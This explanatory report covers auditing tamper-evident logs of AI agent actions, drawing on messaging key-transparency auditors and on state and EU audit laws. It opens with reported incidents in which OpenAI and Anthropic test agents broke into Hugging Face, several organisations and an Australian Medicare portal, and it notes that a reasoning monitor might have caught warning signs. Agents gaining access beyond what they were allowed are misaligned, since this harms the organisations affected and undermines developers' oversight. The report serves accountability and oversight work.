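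According to OpenAI's report, the company's incident response leaders hadn't grasped the message board's significance by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI also had an automated monitor for agents' reasoning, but hadn't yet extended it to this kind of test. The company believes the monitor's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Although this is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, it implies that the agents' reasoning contained warning signs.

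An auditor checking hashes would not have noticed the attack, and outsiders can't learn from those checks what OpenAI's staff knew in June. The dates of the alerts and the decision to continue come from OpenAI, and the investigators weren't allowed to assess the company's response. If OpenAI had also committed to a log of alerts and decisions at the time, outsiders could at least check that it hadn't rewritten them after the attack became public.

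### Anthropic searches its own transcripts

Anthropic found its incidents because it looked for them after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident dated from April. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, had left the models connected to the internet.

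Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations. Neither had noticed anything, whereas Hugging Face had at least known that someone had attacked it. The two organisations had no reason to ask Anthropic for its log, so a right to look up entries under their own names would not have helped them.

Once again, the developer had the evidence but didn't examine it in time. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs are particularly useful here because Anthropic believed that the tests had no internet access. Even an honest entry describing the test settings would probably have included that mistake, which a record of connections to real websites would have revealed.

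Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic didn't find until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Its later, wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. Anthropic used its own models to help work out what had happened.

Outsiders can't independently confirm that there were only four. With a committed log, an auditor could check that Anthropic had counted all its runs and hadn't changed the transcripts since January. Someone would still have to search the transcripts, which at this scale means relying on AI models that can miss things. If Anthropic agreed to open the transcripts, the auditor could rerun the search with another company's model.

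In July, Anthropic was discussing a review that would give METR access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. METR had less access at OpenAI, where it couldn't use the main model at all. The Anthropic review was still only planned when the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) came out on 31 August. The same post mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own test of an Anthropic model. Because the institute had run the test, the public didn't have to wait for Anthropic to search its transcripts.

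### From discovery to disclosure

A developer can find an incident in its records and still delay telling the people affected. The time between the agents' access and the developer's discovery shows how long the evidence went unread or misunderstood. Any delay after that is a failure to disclose:

| Incident | Agents' access | Developer identified it | Affected party heard from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
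| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it reached |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Date not reported |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI agents reportedly gained access to a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme in June. OpenAI found out in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. These dates don't show whether OpenAI discovered the access from its own transcripts or from someone else's records. If the evidence was in its transcripts all along, OpenAI took at least a month to find it.

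An article in The Next Web points out that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A developer that searches its records carefully may therefore have more to report than one that doesn't. The article also mentions researchers' claims that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites the company hadn't disclosed, but doesn't describe their evidence.

A committed agent log could have shown the Australian government that OpenAI's record of the access dated from June and hadn't changed since. To show when it first read that record, OpenAI would also have had to log its searches and alerts, and publish roots covering them before it knew anyone would ask.

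## Who appoints the auditor, and what happens when it refuses to sign?

In practice an operator appoints its own auditor, because it writes the app and decides whose signatures the app will accept. An auditor's refusal to sign matters only if someone acts on the missing signature. Signal's app warns its users. An agent log would need a similar response from someone the developer doesn't control, such as a customer, a counterparty, an insurer or a regulator.

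### The auditors that messaging services use now

| Log | Auditor | Who chose it | Who pays | Can outsiders repeat the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMessage | Apple's internal service | Apple | Apple | Apple describes no way to do so |
| WhatsApp | Cloudflare | Apparently WhatsApp | Not stated | Yes, from public proofs |
| Signal | Cloudflare | Apparently Signal | Not stated | Unclear |
| Signal | Trail of Bits | Apparently Signal | Nobody | Unclear, but the auditor's code is public |

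WhatsApp and Cloudflare had worked together before the key directory audit began, launching Code Verify, a browser extension that checks the code of WhatsApp's web version, in 2022. Meunier and Galicer present key directory auditing as a service that other companies can request, but don't mention a fee. The main evidence that Signal chose Cloudflare as its auditor is the headline of Cloudflare's announcement (2026), "Signal Taps Cloudflare".

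Trail of Bits says that no one, including Signal, pays it for the work. An unpaid auditor has no fee to lose by refusing to sign. It may also have less reason to keep the service running for years, although Trail of Bits gets some publicity from the service and used its announcement to invite companies that want to build key transparency to get in touch.

An auditor's code should be independent, as well as its funding. Cloudflare checks WhatsApp's key directory with Meta's open-source library, so both companies, and any researcher who repeats the audit with that library, could miss the same bug. This risk is lower at Signal because Trail of Bits wrote a separate auditing program.

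### Replacing an auditor that objects

All three operators could replace their auditors by changing the software they ship. In the IETF's design, the operator gives apps the auditor's public key in advance, along with the log's other settings. McMillion expects logs to outlast their auditing arrangements, so the design lets a new auditor start at any version without processing the earlier ones.

A dishonest operator could replace its auditor to skip a step that the auditor had rejected. If the auditor refuses to sign version 700 because an entry has disappeared, the operator can hire another to start from version 701. Like Cloudflare at WhatsApp, the new auditor would accept its starting root without checking it. Apps check that the auditor started early enough for the lookup they are making, but an auditor can meet that requirement without having checked version 700.

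The new auditor could prevent this by insisting on starting from the last root its predecessor signed, so that it would have to examine the same faulty step. The old auditor could also publish its reasons for refusing. Trail of Bits promises to update its announcement if it resets its auditor or changes its signing key, which would at least alert readers to a break in its records. The announcement doesn't describe what the company would publish if it refused to sign.

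The operator could also abandon the disputed log and start a new one. McMillion recommends moving quickly to a new log after a failure, provided that everyone receives the same final root for the old log, users finish checking the old log up to that root, and the owners of entries check that the operator copied them correctly. An AI developer that announced a new logging system a week after its auditor objected would need to meet similar conditions. Otherwise, it could leave the evidence of an incident behind in the old log.

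### One company that audits several services

Cloudflare now audits the key directories of both WhatsApp and Signal. It also keeps the hashes for WhatsApp's web code and the ledger for WhatsApp's Private Processing. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* points out that a company that already carries a large share of the web's traffic has become a check on private messaging for billions of people. A stolen signing key, a serious bug or a secret court order at Cloudflare could weaken several services at once.

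According to the article, Signal's app also requires a signature from Trail of Bits, so Cloudflare can't approve a false history on its own. This addresses the concern well for Signal, though the article adds that two outside auditors may not be enough. It doesn't help WhatsApp, which has named no other outside auditor.

Auditing of agent logs could easily become just as concentrated, because few firms have the staff and computing power to audit a large log. A firm with many clients could refuse to sign much more easily than a small auditor that depended on a single developer's fee, because it could better afford to lose a client. But if every developer used the same large firm, a single mistake there could affect all of their logs.

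### What a missing signature does in Signal

When the auditors' signatures are more than seven days old, Signal's app warns the user that automatic verification is unavailable, but the user can still send messages. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* advises comparing safety numbers by hand and says that a missing verification status "does not indicate a compromised chat".

That advice is reasonable for most failures, because a contact's new phone number or a wrongly set clock can also make the feature unavailable. But users get the same reassurance when a signature is missing because an auditor found tampering. Users can also switch the feature off, which Yen presents as an option for people who would rather not rely on Signal or its auditors. A refusal would therefore mainly harm Signal's reputation, and only if someone worked out why the warnings had appeared.

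Signal, like Apple, also writes the app that does the checking, so it could release a version that ignores missing signatures. On WhatsApp's website, the Code Verify browser extension offers some protection against this. It hashes the code running in Bob's browser and compares the result with the hash that Cloudflare holds for that version. A match can show that Bob is running the code WhatsApp publicly committed to, but not that the code requires an auditor's signature.

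Website certificates have a better division of roles. Major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, and the browser maker is usually not the issuer, so the issuer can't remove the check by updating its own software.

### Who could enforce a refusal over an agent log?

A counterparty's system could do what the browser does. Suppose agent-7 asks a bank to make a payment. The bank's software requests the latest root of the developer's agent log and rejects the payment if the auditor's signature on it is more than a day old. The developer can't switch this check off, because it runs on the bank's computers. But the bank would lose business this way, so it would need a reason to run the check, such as liability for payments that an unaudited agent makes.

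Signature checks by counterparties wouldn't have protected the hosting company. An agent that logs in with a stolen password doesn't identify itself as an agent, so the login wouldn't trigger a check. These checks can exclude unaudited agents from services they try to use openly, but they do little to prevent break-ins.

A business that buys agents could require the auditor's signatures in its contract. If the signatures stopped, it could suspend payment and withdraw the agents' passwords until the signatures resumed. It should run the signature check on its own systems, because a check inside the developer's software has the same weakness as Signal's app. Large customers could negotiate such terms, but someone like Emily would probably have to accept the developer's standard ones. Even a large customer might hesitate to stop agents that its business relies on.

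An insurer that covers damage by agents has its own money at stake, so it could make signed roots a condition of cover or charge more without them. But insurers mostly act when a policy is renewed or someone makes a claim, which may be months after the auditor refused to sign. If the insurer rejected a claim because the log was unsigned, the hosting company could also be left without compensation, so a higher premium might be fairer than cancelling cover.

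A regulator could protect people who have no contract with the developer. It could fine the developer or order it to suspend its agents, if a law gave the regulator that power and the auditor had to report any refusal to sign.

Whoever enforces the rule has to decide how long a signature may be missing. Suppose each auditor's service works 99.9% of the time and outages are independent. One auditor would then be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. With three required auditors, the chance that all are working at a given moment is:

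0.999³ ≈ 0.997

At least one would therefore be down for about two hours a month. A rule that stopped every agent as soon as a signature was late would regularly disrupt customers, who would soon ask for exceptions. A one-day grace period would cover most outages but would have the same drawback as Signal's seven-day one.

Auditors could reduce this problem by signing their rejections as well as their approvals. A missing signature may mean only that an auditor's server is down, so enforcers could wait a day before acting. A signed statement that epoch 700 failed its check is much more serious, so a bank or customer could stop the developer's agents immediately.

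### Letting someone else run the log

The IETF's design also allows third-party management, in which an outside company runs the log instead of only checking it. The company stores the entries and does most of the work of answering lookups. The operator still decides who may look up or change an entry, passes permitted requests to the company and signs new entries.

The operator and the manager can then catch each other's misconduct. If the operator requests a false key for Alice, an honest manager publishes it where Alice's app will find it. If the manager invents a key, apps will reject it because the operator hasn't authorised it. McMillion requires the operator to have a way to detect a split view by the manager. The operator must also make sure nobody submits the same version of an entry twice with different contents. The arrangement still depends on the two companies not colluding.

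Refusal has more force when a separate manager maintains the log, because a manager that refuses to add an invalid change keeps it out altogether. A manager that withdrew could also stop the service, so the operator would need a plan for moving the log elsewhere.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An ordinary auditor sees only hashes and when changes happen, whereas a manager generally learns everything the operator knows, including names, keys, their full history and how often people look up each name.

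An agent log would reveal far more than a key directory. Its manager might see that a company's agents were reading a competitor's patents, or that a particular user had asked about a medical condition. The developer could hide most of this by sending cryptographic commitments instead of the entries themselves, but the manager would still need some readable fields to answer a counterparty's request. The manager also couldn't tell if an entry was missing, because it stores only what the developer sends.

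### Cloudflare's log for Meta's backups

Meta already has Cloudflare keep a log for encrypted backups. WhatsApp and Messenger users can protect their message history with a recovery code. Meta stores the code in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant machines designed to prevent Meta from reading it. Before a phone connects to a group of these machines, called a fleet, it checks the fleet's public keys. Without this check, Meta or an intruder could direct the phone to ordinary computers and collect the code.

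WhatsApp's app has these keys built in. Messenger receives them over the internet so that Meta can add fleets without an app update. According to Meta's *The HSM-based Backup Key Vault* (2026), Cloudflare and Meta both sign each bundle of keys, and Cloudflare keeps an audit log of every bundle. Meta also promises to publish evidence that it set up each new fleet securely, and describes how any user can verify this.

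If Messenger's app enforces both signatures, Cloudflare's refusal would stop phones from using a new fleet. That would be much stronger than a warning, although Meta still writes the app. The privacy risk is also very low, because the bundles hold the keys of Meta's machines and nothing about users.

Meta sets up a new fleet only every few years, so Cloudflare could examine each bundle carefully before signing. Nobody could examine ten million agent actions a day that carefully. A developer could use the same arrangement for rare decisions that affect many agents, such as releasing a new version of the software that writes the agent log or giving agents access to a new kind of tool. An outside company would sign each release and keep its own list of releases, and customers' systems would reject any version not signed by both companies.

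### The audit that Illinois requires

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance.

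The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's results. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Those could include agent logs if, for example, the auditor needed them to check whether the developer had responded to incidents as it promised. But an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't mention agent logs in its audit provisions, so an auditor would have to argue for access. The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the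 auditor to read the material on its premises.

That version defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Deleting one hosting company's files would fall far below that threshold. The audit would mainly cover the developer's policies for preventing much larger disasters.

The lead auditor must sign the report and describe any material failures to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit provisions of that version don't automatically stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the enacted law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, though the developer must keep the report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

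### California's register of auditors

California regulates the auditors instead. CIO Dive reported that the state's governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

The state must set up the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have extended the job ban for 12 months after the audit. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer it for prosecution or other enforcement.

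The auditor gives its report to the company it has examined. AB 1405 doesn't itself give auditors a right to see agent logs. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards infrastructure for future audit requirements.

### European logging duties and voluntary promises

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 21 lets an authority demand access to these logs if it gives its reasons. But the act doesn't require providers to publish roots or have an outside auditor check the logs for tampering.

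The high-risk category covers particular uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that deletes old backups would probably fall outside it. The start dates for the duties have also moved, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and these terms concern how a company governs itself and don't create a right to inspect agent logs.

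Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could see far more than an auditor who receives only hashes, if the company agrees to open its agent logs. The terms of access matter because a company may choose what the evaluator sees, as OpenAI did when it selected the transcripts for METR. The pledges create no legal duty, so an evaluator whom the company shut out might have no remedy except to protest publicly.

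### Assurance reports about controls

The audits in Illinois and the White House accord are more like an accountant's examination than like Cloudflare's checks. Apple already commissions such examinations for Private Cloud Compute, its AI servers, and publishes the results as SOC 3 reports, a format created by the American accountants' institute. An independent auditor examines Apple's controls over how it sets up, verifies and protects the servers, and gives "reasonable assurance" that those controls worked throughout the audit period.

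Apple issues a report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months. The auditor gives no opinion on Apple's AI services, so the reports wouldn't help someone find out what an AI system had done.

A cryptographic auditor recomputes every change to a log, and if the proofs are public, anyone can repeat the calculation. An accountant interviews staff, inspects procedures and tests samples, so readers have to trust the accountant's judgement. But an accountant can examine things that can't be checked with hashes, such as whether engineers can switch off logging or whether anyone investigates alerts.

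For an agent log, accountants could do the test for missing entries that Zhao describes. They might choose 200 outgoing connections from the developer's network records, or 200 payments from its bank statements, and look for each one in the log. If 1% of such actions had no entry and the sample was random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Accountants would do better to get the payment records from the bank than from the developer. Published roots would also stop the developer from adding missing entries after learning which payments the accountants had chosen.
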